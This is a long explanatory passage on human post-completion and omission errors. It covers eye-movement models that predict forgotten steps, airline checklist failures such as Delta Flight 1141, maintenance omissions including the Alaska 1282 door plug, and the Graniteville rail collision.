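The static cue probably failed for the same reason as the pilot's clock with no alarm. A player who sees it early has to remember it until the ship is destroyed, which is what players find hard. But the two cues differed in more than timing, because the successful one was also dynamic, and something that changes on a screen catches the eye. According to Ratwani and Trafton, another 2008 study by Byrne compared a cue that came just before the step with one present from the start of the task, and found that timing mattered more than any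 other aspect of the cue's design.

### The case against constant prompts

Ratwani and Trafton give three reasons not to show a cue every time the step is due, even if a well-timed cue eliminates the error. People find constant prompts annoying, the prompts clutter screens that already hold a lot of information, and people stop noticing anything that is always there.

The last of these is the most serious, because a prompt that nobody notices is useless, however well it worked at first. Ratwani and Trafton cite as evidence a study of banner advertisements on web pages. People have less reason to ignore an arrow pointing at the button they need than to ignore an advertisement, so the comparison may overstate the problem. The worry is still reasonable. When a machine beeps on every withdrawal, most of the people who hear it are already reaching for their card, and they learn that they don't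 need the beep.

Ratwani and Trafton apply the objection both to prompts that stay on screen throughout a task and to prompts that appear each time a step is due. Chung and Byrne's results suggest treating the two differently, since a cue that appeared when the step was due worked perfectly in their experiment. But a short experiment with students can't show whether the cue would still work after a year of daily use.

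### Predicting the error from eye movements

Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton, in *Predicting Postcompletion Errors using Eye Movements*, proposed in 2008 that a computer should prompt only the people who are about to forget. They had 38 students fill orders for ships on a screen modeled on the doughnut machine. After a window confirmed the order, the students still had to click a "Complete Contract" button. They forgot it 51.3 percent of the time when a 15-second interruption came just before that click, and 2.6 percent of the time in orders without an interruption. The researchers recorded where the students looked before each of these clicks or errors, and fitted an equation to the results:

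logit = 0.12 + 0.63*F* − 5.7*L* − 0.001*t*

*F* is the number of fixations (brief pauses of the gaze on one spot) since the student closed the confirmation window or came back from the interruption. *L* is 1 if any of these fixations fell on the last button and 0 otherwise. *t* is the time in milliseconds. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of an error, so the probability of an error is 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)).

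Every extra fixation raises the risk. The minus sign in front of the time is surprising because a fading memory should make an error more likely as time passes. But this was the task in which time had no significant effect, and Ratwani and Trafton left time out when they built a working system.

The 2008 paper also prints a constant of −5.62 where the later papers have 0.12. The later value must be right. With −5.62, a student who had looked around once without seeing the button would have a risk of about 1 percent, but the 2008 paper puts the risk at about 50 percent for students who made only a few fixations and missed the button.

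The working system shows a large red arrow pointing at the button when the probability of an error reaches 75 percent, which corresponds to a logit of ln 3, or about 1.10. For someone who has not looked at the button, the logit after *F* fixations is 0.12 + 0.63*F*. This reaches 1.10 when *F* is 1.55, so the arrow appears at the second fixation. For someone who has looked at it, the logit is 0.12 − 5.7 + 0.63*F*. This reaches 1.10 when *F* is 10.6, so the arrow appears at the eleventh.

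| Fixations so far | Risk if the person has not looked at the button | Risk if the person has looked at it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 80% (arrow) | 1.3% |
| 5 | 96% | 8% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 67% |
| 11 | 99.9% | 79% (arrow) |

The system that Ratwani and colleagues described in 2008 waited longer, for more than four fixations if the person had not looked at the button and 17 if they had. The missing time term probably explains much of the difference. If a fixation lasts a quarter of a second, the term lowers the logit by 0.25 with each fixation, and the full equation reaches 75 percent at the third and eighteenth fixations respectively. So dropping the term, which was not statistically significant, made the system intervene noticeably sooner. For most purposes, it now shows the arrow if the person's first two fixations miss the button.

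### Does the arrow work?

Ratwani and Trafton chose the 75 percent threshold using recordings of 30 new students doing the ship task. At that level, the equation flagged 15 of the 18 errors and wrongly flagged 11 of 208 correct actions. On the share-trading task, the same threshold flagged 25 of the 27 errors but also 37 of 365 correct actions, so most of the alarms on that task were false.

For the live test, another 30 students did the ship task, 15 with the system and 15 without. Each student filled 12 orders and was interrupted during half of them. The students without the system forgot the last step in 17 of 180 orders (9.4 percent), and 11 of the 15 forgot it at least once. The students with the system forgot it 3 times (1.7 percent). The arrow appeared on 25 of their 180 orders (13.9 percent). It did not appear for two of the three errors, and for the third it appeared in time but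 the student still forgot the step.

If the students with the system would otherwise have forgotten as often as the others, about 15 of the 25 arrows were needed and about 10 were not. Ten unnecessary arrows among 15 people is a small nuisance. The students with the system also did not neglect the arithmetic that interrupted them, since both groups solved about the same number of problems with the same accuracy.

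The experiment compared the system only with no prompt, not with an arrow on every order, so it can't show that predicting errors works better than prompting everyone. Chung and Byrne's simpler cue appears to have done slightly better, because it eliminated the error in their game. The argument for prediction depends on people tiring of a prompt they see every time, and 12 orders are too few for that to happen.

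False alarms would also be a bigger problem outside the laboratory, where people forget less often. If people omitted a step once in 1,000 times and the system performed as it did on the 30 recorded students, then in 10,000 uses it would catch about 8 of the 10 errors and show about 530 arrows to people who were about to do the right thing. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, since experienced users who have not just been interrupted tend to look straight at the button and click it. But it would have to be much lower before users saw the arrow as a sign that something was wrong. Ratwani and Trafton suggest lowering the threshold where an error could be disastrous. This would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms, and they acknowledge that users could stop trusting the system.

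Some evidence suggests that the equation doesn't depend on the oddities of the experiments. In a version of the share-trading task that left the entered details on the screen, so people could see how far they had got, the equation caught more than 87 percent of errors and wrongly flagged fewer than 8 percent of correct actions. In four experiments, it also caught 9 of the 11 errors that happened without an interruption just before the last step. The threshold may not carry over so well. When Ratwani and Trafton fitted a separate equation to the share-trading task in 2009, its best threshold was 30 percent. A new equation for a new device will need its own threshold.

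Ratwani and Trafton do not expect the method to work for errors in the middle of a task unless it uses different measures. Someone who has lost their place halfway through an order may look at several plausible buttons, so a glance at the correct one is weak evidence of what they will do.

They propose using the system in hospitals, where doctors who order drugs by computer sometimes forget to log off after finishing a patient's order. A colleague may then enter an order without realizing that the previous patient's record is still open, and the wrong patient gets the drug. An eye tracker could warn the first doctor before they leave the screen. Alternatively, the software could ask the second doctor to confirm the patient's name before accepting a new order. This would be a forcing function on the next task, like the car that won't start without its fuel cap, and it would work without predicting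 what the first doctor was about to forget.

The ship task could have used the same alternative. The computer could detect whether a student had clicked "Complete Contract", since it beeped at those who had not, so it could have disabled the "Next Order" button until they did. An eye tracker makes most sense where the software can recognize that a step is due but changing what the controls do is impractical.

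Ratwani and Trafton think airliner cockpits are such a place. Pilots enter the route into a computer called the flight management system, and on some versions they have to press an "execute" button after editing it. They occasionally forget, and the autopilot then follows the old route while the crew and air traffic controllers expect the new one. Replacing the computers in every aircraft would be very expensive, and researchers have already fitted eye trackers in real cockpits for other purposes. However, errors are harder to predict in a cockpit than on a laboratory screen, because a pilot who looks away from the button may be forgetting it or just checking an instrument or answering a radio call.

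## Delta Flight 1141 and the limits of cockpit checklists

Airlines guard against forgotten steps mainly with checklists, which cost far less than rebuilding a cockpit or fitting it with eye trackers. Pilots read through a printed list together before each stage of a flight. For some of the most dangerous omissions, an alarm should also sound if they miss the step. On August 31, 1988, the crew of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 forgot to set the wing flaps and slats for takeoff at Dallas-Fort Worth and answered the checklist incorrectly. The alarm did not sound, and 14 people died in the crash.

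The unset flaps on Delta Flight 1141, like those on Northwest Flight 255, were a missed preparation rather than a post-completion error. The accident is still relevant here because every check meant to catch the omission failed, and people use the same kinds of checks to catch forgotten last steps.

### From the queue to the runway

Dismukes (2007), in *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings*, describes how the crew of the three-engine Boeing 727 shut down one engine to save fuel while waiting in a long line to take off. When they were fourth in line, they restarted it and began their checklists. The controller unexpectedly told them to pass the planes ahead and cleared them for takeoff 30 seconds later, less than a minute after they had begun restarting the engine.

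The crew hurried through the remaining items. When the flight engineer, who was reading the list aloud, came to the flaps, the first officer replied "Fifteen, fifteen, green light." The two numbers meant that the inner and outer flaps were at 15 degrees, and the green light meant that the slats were out, but the crew had set neither the flaps nor the slats. Investigators timed the exchange on the cockpit voice recorder. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) reports that the reply came less than a second after the question, which left almost no time to look at the flap handle, the dial and the light.

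The takeoff run felt normal. According to *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aircraft stayed in the air for about 22 seconds. It hit an antenna about 1,000 feet beyond the runway and came to rest about 2,200 feet further on, where fire helped destroy it. Of the 108 people on board, 12 passengers and two crew members died, and 26 people were seriously injured.

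In its finding on the cause, quoted by the Aviation Safety Network, the board blamed the captain's and first officer's "inadequate cockpit discipline" and the failure of the warning system. It also criticized Delta and the FAA. The board had some reason to complain about discipline, since the pilots had chatted with a flight attendant for 13 minutes just before takeoff, in breach of federal rules (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988).

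But the NTSB found no evidence that Delta's crews used checklists very differently from crews at other airlines. At the public hearing, the first officer and the flight engineer both recalled occasions when someone had answered the flaps question with what they expected to see. If this habit was common across the industry, one crew's lack of discipline can't be the whole explanation.

### A habitual step without its cue

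Dismukes counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that crew error caused or contributed to. In five of them, a forgotten routine step played a central part. Two crews, including Flight 1141's, left the flaps and slats unset. A third didn't switch the hydraulic pumps to high before landing, so the landing gear didn't come down. A fourth didn't turn on the heating that keeps ice out of the airspeed probes. The fifth didn't arm the spoilers, panels that help an aircraft stop, and ran off the end of a wet runway. In all five, the other pilot missed the omission, and so did the crew when they ran the checklist.

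Five out of 27 is nearly a fifth, but that share doesn't measure how well checklists usually work. An omission that a checklist catches doesn't cause an accident, so it isn't counted. Serious accidents were also very rare, at about one in 5 million departures in developed countries.

The pilots in these accidents were highly experienced and had done the forgotten step thousands of times. Nearly all the memory failures in the pilots' reports described earlier were also failures to act on an intention. Dismukes cautions that pilots are more likely to report errors that could get them into trouble, because filing a report gives them immunity from prosecution for the error.

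Dismukes suspects that experience can make some steps easier to forget. Experienced pilots don't separately plan to lower the landing gear on each flight. The intention is part of a routine in which each step cues the next, as in the laboratory tasks. At some airlines, for example, the captain calls for the flaps right after the checklist that follows engine start, before the aircraft moves. Finishing that checklist cues the call, and the view of the parking area probably helps.

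Suppose there is slush on the taxiway. The crew leave the flaps up so that the wheels don't throw freezing slush onto them, and plan to set the flaps just before takeoff. By then, they have long since finished the usual checklist and left the parking area, so they have to notice for themselves that they have reached the end of the taxi while busy with other preparations. Putting off a habitual step has turned it into a one-time intention, but they may not realize this and so may not give themselves a reminder.

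A cue can also disappear even when nobody has postponed a task. Dismukes tells of an airline captain who landed a private plane with its wheels up. The captain normally flew alongside the runway before turning to land, and lowered the wheels when the runway passed under the wing. This time the captain flew straight in, so that cue never appeared.

Something similar seems to have happened on Northwest Flight 255. According to Degani and Wiener, Northwest's pilots usually finished the taxi checklist within a minute or two of starting to move. New weather and runway information distracted this crew, and by the time they had dealt with it, they had left the part of the airport where pilots normally began the list.

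Investigators can't know why nobody on Flight 1141 thought of the flaps, but the checklist's design made the omission harder to catch. Delta listed the flaps in the short part of the taxi checklist that followed a delayed engine start. To save fuel, the crew put off restarting the engine, which also delayed the flap check. The early clearance then left them little time for either.

A brief pause may help people remember to return to an interrupted task. Dismukes reports an experiment in which people had to return to a block of questions after another block interrupted it. They remembered 48 percent of the time when the interrupting block appeared at once, and 65 percent of the time when they first saw a blank screen for four seconds. Showing a written reminder during those four seconds worked no better than the blank screen.

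### Two ways to use a list

Wiener testified in the Flight 255 investigation that he knew of no research on how to design a checklist. Degani and Wiener then watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one airline, interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines, and read accident and incident reports. They found that airlines used checklists in two main ways.

With a do-list, pilots set up the aircraft as they read. One pilot says "flaps," and the other sets them and announces the new position. The crew don't have to remember the steps, but they go through them only once, so if an interruption makes them skip a line, they have no second pass in which to find the mistake.

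With a challenge-response list, the pilots first set everything from memory, usually moving across the panels in a fixed order called a flow. They then use the list to verify the most important items. One pilot reads "flaps," both look, and the other states the position. The pilots therefore have two chances to get each listed item right, and both of them check it. Most airlines preferred this method or combined it with do-lists for jobs such as starting the engines.

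The second pass helps only if the pilots look at what they are checking. Degani and Wiener saw pilots recite the list from memory while the card stayed in its slot, or read out several items and answer them all at once. Some pilots with long lists saved time by setting switches as they read, so they made only one pass.

A paper card also doesn't show how far the crew have got. Some pilots kept a thumb beside the current item, but had to hold it there through any interruption. Degani and Wiener cite estimates from nuclear power plants that operators omit one item in 100 when they don't tick items off, and three in 1,000 when they do. One airline's Boeing 757 checklist had 50 items between engine start and takeoff, while another's had 13. If pilots skipped one item in 100 at random, they would miss at least one on about 40 percent of flights with the long list and 12 percent with the short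 one. The nuclear estimates may not hold in a cockpit, but they show how quickly the risk grows with the length of the list.

A shorter list is also risky, because nobody verifies the items the airline leaves off. Managers and lawyers also find it hard to defend leaving an item off after an accident. But some pilots run these lists up to ten times a day, and if a list is too long, they may check only the items they consider deadly to miss.

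Degani and Wiener recommend putting the most critical items first, before anything can interrupt, and finishing the taxi checklist close to the gate. They also recommend checking the flaps again just before takeoff, because a change of runway can require a new setting. They want pilots to touch each control and state its actual position, because it's too easy to say "set" or "checked" without looking.

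Checking the flaps near the gate would have given Flight 1141's crew more time. Having the crew state the actual flap position instead of answering "set" evidently wasn't enough, since the first officer answered "fifteen, fifteen, green light," and all of it was wrong. After enough flights with the flaps at 15 degrees, that answer can become as automatic as "set."

### What an observer saw on 60 flights

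*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports how crews used checklists on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, rode in the spare cockpit seat on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every deviation from written procedures, however small. He counted 899, or about 15 per flight. Of these, 194 concerned checklists, 391 concerned monitoring the aircraft and the other pilot, and 314 concerned procedures for operating the aircraft.

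The checklist deviations were of six kinds:

| Checklist deviation | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Skipping the flow and setting items while reading the list | 48 |
| Answering without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 |
| Omitting an item, or doing it incorrectly or incompletely | 42 |
| Starting the list at a bad time | 31 |
| Running the list from memory | 17 |
| Failing to call for the list | 13 |

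Only 18 percent of the deviations were caught and corrected. The rate was 35 percent for operating procedures, 14 percent for checklists and 6 percent for monitoring. When a pilot forgot to call for a whole checklist, the other pilot suggested running it in 10 of 13 cases. But crews corrected only one of the 48 cases in which someone skipped the flow.

The overall figure of 18 percent understates how well crews caught dangerous errors. Berman counted 137 late or missing calls of "1,000 feet to go," which pilots should make as they approach a new altitude. A chime sounds at the same point, so the other pilot had little reason to object. The errors most like unset flaps were systems in the wrong setting, and crews corrected 32 of those 62 errors. That is much better than 18 percent, but still poor for a procedure built around checking everything twice.

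Rank seems to have affected who spoke up. Captains corrected 27.9 percent of the deviations first officers made while flying, but first officers corrected only 12.1 percent of those captains made while flying. Berman couldn't tell whether first officers noticed fewer problems or noticed them and kept quiet.

Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of deviations on 31 flights. Of these deviations, 89 percent had no effect beyond weakening a safeguard, and 44, or about 9 percent, left the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as flying at the wrong speed or with a system set incorrectly.

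Dismukes and Berman stress that pilots made few errors for the number of chances they had, and estimate that the error rate per opportunity was probably well under 1 percent. One airline's checklists had 197 challenges and responses in total, and a pilot could get each one wrong in several ways. Crews averaged 3.2 checklist deviations per flight, about 1.6 percent of 197, so the rate falls below 1 percent only if each item counts as several opportunities. Crews did the great majority of items correctly by either count.

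There was only one observer, so nobody could check how consistently he recorded what he saw. He was sometimes too busy taking notes to see everything. The crews also knew he was there, which may have made them more careful than usual.

### Answering without looking

Flight 1141's first officer gave the correct checklist response without checking that it was true. The 43 cases in the second row of the table involved the same error. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) gives two examples. One captain was looking down at a flight bag when he answered that the doors were closed. A cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the mistake. Another captain looked straight at a switch that was off and said "On."

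These errors may have different causes. The first captain may have relied on memory, which seems reasonable when a pilot has just finished the flow and checked everything once. But a pilot who has set the same switch on thousands of flights, perhaps including one that morning, can mistake a memory of an earlier flight for a memory of this one, which Dismukes and Berman call source memory confusion. The second captain may have seen the switch as on because he or she expected it to be, as it almost always was at that point.

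Telling pilots to look therefore solves only part of the problem. Berman could judge only which way the pilots' heads were turned, so he probably missed some cases where a pilot faced the correct panel but didn't take in the setting.

Pilots also get little feedback that would correct the habit. If a pilot answers without looking and the switch is in the right position, nothing goes wrong. The pilot can do this for years without finding out that the check no longer catches errors.

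A second check is useful only if it can succeed when the first has failed. Suppose a crew forgets to set the flaps on one flight in 1,000, and a separate inspection misses one such omission in 100. Unset flaps would then go unnoticed once in 100,000 flights. But if the inspection missed half of the omissions, roughly the rate at which Berman saw wrong system settings go uncorrected, unset flaps would go unnoticed once in 2,000 flights.

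On Flight 1141, the checklist was not independent of the crew's own chance to notice the missing step, because the same hurry left them little time to notice it or inspect it. A pilot who answers a checklist from memory will also answer wrongly when he or she falsely remembers doing the step, which is when the checklist is needed. The same problem could affect a surgical checklist that a team answers aloud from memory.

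Dismukes and Berman say that simply telling pilots to follow procedures will have limited effect, because practiced actions become fast and automatic and airlines press crews to leave on time. They suggest practical habits instead. Berman saw one first officer point to each item on the overhead panel while calling it out, which drew both pilots' attention to the switch and probably slowed them down a little.

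Many pilots also switch on the taxi light when they receive permission to land, so that the switch will later show whether they have it. Several pilots on the observed flights did this, but only one made a point of looking at the switch on every approach, at 500 feet. The others relied on happening to notice it. Both pointing and the fixed look at 500 feet are sensible, but Dismukes and Berman didn't measure how many errors they prevent.

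### The alarm as a last defense

The Boeing 727 had an alarm for the error Flight 1141's crew made. A horn should have sounded when they pushed the throttles forward with the flaps and slats retracted. The NTSB traced the horn's failure to a switch connected to one engine's throttle. Someone had bent a metal tab so far that the part meant to press the switch could slide past it, and the contacts inside were contaminated. When investigators tried the switch at the crash site, it failed on the first two attempts.

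Three weeks before the crash, inspectors had noted that the takeoff warning horn was weak and intermittent. Mechanics replaced it, tested the system and returned the aircraft to service. The old horn worked properly after the repair shop cleaned its contacts, so the fault may have been in the switch. The horn was easy to reach and replace, and mechanics would usually look no further if the system then passed a test, although a system with an intermittent fault can easily pass a single test.

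The FAA had also ordered a review of these alarms after Flight 255, because that aircraft's warning system had failed too. Officials approved the bulletin in June 1988, but it didn't reach the office responsible for Delta until August 30, the day before the crash. An inspector mailed it to Delta two weeks after the accident.

An alarm like this is hard to rely on because it is silent both when everything is fine and when it is broken. A crew who set the flaps correctly on every flight would never learn from an ordinary takeoff that the horn no longer worked. The NTSB recommended that crews test the system before every flight, which would at least catch a constant failure. But the test would be another item to remember, and it could miss a fault that comes and goes.

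When a takeoff alarm works, the crew stop and set the flaps, and few people hear about it, so these accidents don't show that the alarms usually fail. Degani and Wiener quote a pilot whose experience was very close to Flight 1141's. The pilot had shut down an engine in a long line of planes, and the airline didn't allow crews to finish the taxi checklist with one engine off. Later, with another aircraft about to land on the same runway, the pilot pushed the throttles forward without going back to the checklist. A recorded voice announced "flaps/slats," and the crew realized what they had missed.

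Pilots can also misinterpret a working alarm. Dismukes and Berman describe the Helios Airways flight that left Cyprus on August 14, 2005, with its pressurization on manual instead of automatic, apparently because maintenance staff had left it that way. The pilots missed the setting while preparing the aircraft and again during two checklists. As the cabin lost pressure, a horn sounded. The same horn was also used as a takeoff alarm, and the pilots apparently mistook it for that, although they were already climbing. They lost consciousness, and the aircraft flew on until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people on board.

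### Checklists that sense the aircraft

Some electronic checklists, which Dismukes and Berman call integrated checklists, can detect whether the crew have done a step, so they don't rely entirely on what a pilot says. Others only display the list on a screen. In one manufacturer's integrated version, items that are already set correctly appear in green and the rest in white, so the crew can go straight to what remains. If Flight 1141 had had such a list with a sensor on the flaps, the flaps item would have stayed white whatever the first officer said.

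A display of this kind also has an advantage over an alarm that sounds only when something is wrong. The crew see the item turn green on every normal flight, so they have a good chance of noticing a sensor that has stopped responding, although they might not notice one stuck on green.

These systems sense only some of the items. A pilot still has to look at and confirm the rest, and can still confirm them out of habit. Even a simple screen helps crews keep their place, though, because it marks finished items and tracks skipped ones. In 2010, Dismukes and Berman expected the next generation to warn crews who were about to enter a new stage of flight with a checklist unfinished, and to move postponed items automatically to a later list. Crews would then no longer have to remember those items unaided.

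A 1982 simulator experiment that Degani and Wiener describe supports the basic idea. It compared a paper checklist with a computerized one that could sense the aircraft's state. Crews made significantly fewer errors with the computerized checklist but took significantly longer to finish. The researchers thought training or a better keyboard would probably remove the delay.

Boeing later built an electronic checklist for its 777 to address known problems with paper checklists, as its designers explained in *Design of the Electronic Checklist on the Boeing 777 Flight Deck* (1995). In *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, Boorman (2001) assessed the benefits using two decades of airline accidents and concluded that such systems reduce or eliminate several types of error. Past accidents can show which errors a better checklist might have caught, but they are weaker evidence of how often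 crews using the new system still make mistakes. Boorman also worked for Boeing, which sells the system.

Evidence from everyday flights is harder to find. Only one of the 60 flights in Dismukes and Berman's study had an electronic checklist, so they couldn't compare it with paper. A literature review, *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists*, found some improvement but also new kinds of error. Sensing checklists seem likely to prevent some omissions, but these studies don't reliably show how many.

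Dismukes and Berman also warn that pilots could come to depend on the display and do the flow less carefully. The sensor would then replace the crew's own first check, and they would be more likely to miss a step that it didn't cover or sensed wrongly.

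## Parts left off aircraft and a railway switch left open

Pilots who forget to set the flaps find out within a minute, because they are on board when the aircraft fails to climb. Mechanics and railway crews, however, may go home before anyone depends on the step they left out. Hobbs (2008), in *An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance*, notes that crews and passengers rely on maintenance work for months or years afterward. An omission in such work can create a latent hazard, a dangerous condition that does no harm until a later event or person triggers it.

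A latent hazard can last a long time. In August 1985, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 crashed into a mountain after its rear pressure bulkhead failed, and 520 people died. Years earlier, repairers had joined part of the bulkhead with two plates where the instructions called for one, so the joint relied on a single row of rivets. The aircraft made over 12,000 flights and went through six major inspections before the joint gave way. This was a faulty repair rather than an omission, but a missing part can go unnoticed in the same way.

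### Why reassembly invites omissions

James Reason illustrates the problem with a bolt that carries eight nuts, each with its own place. A mechanic can take them off in only one order, because the outermost nut has to come off first, but can put them back in 40,320 (8!) different orders, only one of which is right.

That count assumes that all eight nuts go back on. If at least one is left off, there are another 69,281 ways to reassemble the bolt, counting each order separately. Even a mechanic who always gets the order right can leave nuts off in 255 ways, since each nut can be on or off and only one of the 2⁸ = 256 combinations has all eight on.

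What the mechanic can see matters more than these counts, which are not probabilities because no mechanic picks up nuts at random. During removal, the bolt works like an interlock, because the next nut is always in view and has to come off before the mechanic can reach the one behind it. During reassembly, the mechanic has to remember or look up what comes next, and can fit the third nut without the second. Once the outer nut is tight, nothing obvious shows that one is missing underneath. On an aircraft, a panel may then cover the whole assembly.

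Much of this reassembly follows work on equipment that had nothing wrong with it. Hobbs notes that preventive maintenance often means taking apart a working system to inspect it, whereas doctors would not open up healthy patients at regular intervals to check their organs. Mechanics know these regular jobs well, so they are unlikely to make mistakes through ignorance. They are more likely to make absent-minded errors, such as forgetting to install a component.

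Most maintenance errors fall into recurrent patterns, according to *Human Performance Problems in Maintenance*, and omission seems to be the most common. When Reason analyzed 122 maintenance incidents at an airline, 56 percent were omissions. The largest group was fasteners left undone or only partly done. Others were caps left loose or missing, locking pins left in place, and tools left in the aircraft. A forgotten pin or tool counts as an omission because the mechanic should have removed it, as with a surgical sponge left in a patient.

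The 56 percent figure covers only incidents that somebody noticed and recorded. Some errors are easier to notice than others, so omissions could make up a larger or smaller share of all the errors mechanics make. The figure also doesn't measure how often a mechanic omits something per job. But Johnson and Watson (2000), in *Reducing Installation Error in Airline Maintenance*, report that many airline studies have found omissions to be the most common maintenance error, so the ranking doesn't depend on one airline.

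Johnson and Watson studied about 150 incidents from two large airlines and a repair station. Problems with information were among the leading contributing factors, and in half of those cases the mechanic hadn't used information that was available. One company also recorded steps that a whole group of mechanics habitually skipped, such as a test that took too long and that the equipment passed 99.9 percent of the time. A reminder won't help with this kind of omission, because the mechanics remember the test and have learned from experience that skipping it rarely matters.

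Johnson and Watson suggest that their recommendations could cut errors by more than half. This figure is a projection. They had planned to collect the data within six months, introduce changes and measure the effect, but collecting enough data took about 14 months.

Airlines discover some omissions quickly. If a mechanic leaves in the pins that lock an aircraft's landing gear, the aircraft has to return to the gate, so the airline learns of the mistake the same day. Hobbs estimates that a gate delay costs an average of $17,000 an hour for an aircraft as large as a Boeing 747-400.

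Another omission left an Eastern Airlines aircraft without engine power over the sea in 1983. The three-engine Lockheed L-1011 was descending toward Nassau, in the Bahamas, with 172 people on board when a light warned of low oil pressure in the center engine. The crew shut that engine down and turned back to Miami. Fifteen minutes later, the right engine stopped, and five minutes after that, the left one did too. The aircraft glided from 13,000 feet to about 4,000 feet before the crew restarted the center engine, and they landed on that engine alone.

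Mechanics had refitted the magnetic chip detectors, which catch metal particles in the oil, without their rubber sealing rings on all three engines, and the oil leaked out. An airliner has several engines because they are unlikely to fail together, but this protection disappears when mechanics make the same omission on each one. A year and a half earlier, the airline had started removing and inspecting the detectors every 22 hours of flying to catch engine trouble, which also gave mechanics frequent chances to leave the rings off.

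### The door plug on Alaska Airlines Flight 1282

Minutes after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon, on January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of the Boeing 737 Max 9. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an extra emergency exit. The escaping air pulled objects out of the cabin, and seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The pilots landed safely.

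Four bolts should have stopped the plug from moving vertically. They were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, and without them the plug gradually shifted out of position, according to AVweb's *NTSB Cites Boeing, FAA Shortcomings In Alaska Door Plug Final Report*. While the aircraft was at Boeing's factory, a crew from Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that made the plug, needed to replace some rivets, which meant somebody had to take out the bolts and open the plug. Fortune (2024) reported that a photo from after the rivet repair, in a text message between Boeing employees, showed the plug without its bolts.

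The investigators never found out who closed the plug. They never found the four bolts either, and think someone probably threw them away. Any one of the bolts could have prevented the blowout, according to Michigan Public (2025).

Boeing didn't catch the omission because nobody had documented the work on the plug. Without a record, no quality inspector checked that the plug was properly closed, according to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. Boeing's procedures also allowed only certain technicians to open or close these plugs, and none of them was working when someone closed this one.

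The inspection depended on the first worker filling in the record that brought an inspector, so it was not an independent check. A specialist following the procedure would probably have filled in the record and refitted the bolts. Someone working outside the procedure was more likely to leave out either step, which made the inspection least reliable when Boeing most needed it. Flight 1141's checklist similarly depended on a crew with time to look at the flaps.

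The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also faulted the FAA, whose inspections had not resolved Boeing's recurring record-keeping problems, according to Flying's *NTSB Determines Probable Cause of Door Plug Accident*.

The timing resembles a post-completion error, because the bolts had to be refitted after the rivet repair for which the plug was opened. But the person who closed the plug may have forgotten the bolts, not known about them, or closed it temporarily and expected a colleague to finish the job. The emphasis on training suggests that ignorance is at least as likely as forgetting. The accident is much better evidence of how records and inspections can fail together than of how memory fails.

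The NTSB recommended that Boeing train its workers better, track the removal of parts, and redesign the plug for new aircraft and those already flying, according to Flying's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure*. Boeing and Spirit were already working on a backup that would hold the plug even without its bolts. As of June 2025, the FAA was not expected to certify it before 2026.

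A backup like this makes the omission less dangerous, whether the worker forgot the bolts or never knew about them. It doesn't remind the worker to install them or block the next step until they are in. But a plug that stays in place without its bolts gives no sign that they are missing, so a factory could leave them out of many aircraft before anyone noticed.

### The switch at Graniteville

We can learn more about forgetting from the Graniteville collision of January 2005, mentioned earlier as a strict case of a post-completion error, because investigators knew whose job the last step was and could ask him what he remembered.

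Norfolk Southern's local freight train P22 had work to do at a textile mill in Graniteville, South Carolina. To reach the mill's track, the crew had to move a hand-operated switch so that it led off the main line. When they finished, they had to set it back. Secondary accounts disagree about who left it in the wrong position. In its letter to the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates US railroad safety, the NTSB states that resetting the switch was the brakeman's job.

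The brakeman and the conductor had been on duty since 7 a.m. and reached the mill at about 6:10 p.m. The law limited them to 12 hours of work, so they had about 50 minutes to finish and secure the train. They left at about 7 p.m. with the switch still set toward the mill. The brakeman later told investigators he was sure "in his mind" that he had left everything properly set, but not "100 percent" sure that he had reset the switch.

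He had also told the dispatcher that the crew no longer needed the main line, and he knew this certified the line as ready for other trains. The NTSB thought he was unlikely to have done this if he had doubted the switch. In its finding on the cause, the NTSB named the crew, not just the brakeman. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Operating Rules* (2008), the railroad's own rule made whoever handled the switch mainly responsible, but other crew members were also responsible if they were in a position to see it.

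The line had no signals to warn an approaching train. At 2:39 a.m., more than seven and a half hours after the crew had left, a freight train came through at about 47 miles per hour, turned off at the switch and hit the parked train. Three tank cars of chlorine derailed and one broke open. The gas killed the engineer and eight other people. About 554 people went to hospital with breathing difficulties, and about 5,400 had to leave their homes.

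The approaching crew had little chance to prevent the collision. In tests, investigators who knew what to look for could identify the sign on the switch from only about 566 feet away. At 47 miles per hour, a train covers that distance in just over eight seconds, which isn't long enough to notice the sign, react and stop.

Both members of that crew survived the crash itself, so without the chlorine leak nobody would have died or been seriously hurt. The brakeman's error was the same whatever the next train was carrying. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* warns that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume a fatal error must have been a huge blunder, when it may have been an ordinary slip.

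The NTSB suggested four possible reasons why the crew didn't reset the switch. The step had little connection with their other tasks. They were rushing to beat the time limit. They had finished their main job of moving cars and were thinking about securing the train and going off duty. And they couldn't see the switch from where they were working. At least three of these match the features Reason used to predict which steps people leave out.

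The board didn't decide how much each reason mattered, and no one could tell from a single accident. Finishing the main job may have made the brakeman forget the switch, but the rush or the darkness may have too. The doughnut-machine experiments left a similar question unanswered.

The board also listed the lack of any reminder as a contributing cause. When the crew finished securing the train, its front was about 342 feet from the switch, but they couldn't see the switch's sign in the dark. They then left along a road beside the track. They could have seen the switch's position from there, but had no reason to look.

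### Forms, briefings and fines

The Federal Railroad Administration issued a safety advisory four days after the accident. The agency urged railroads to have conductors fill in a switch position form, and to have crews talk to each other and to the dispatcher about how they left the switches. It also recommended more training and oversight.

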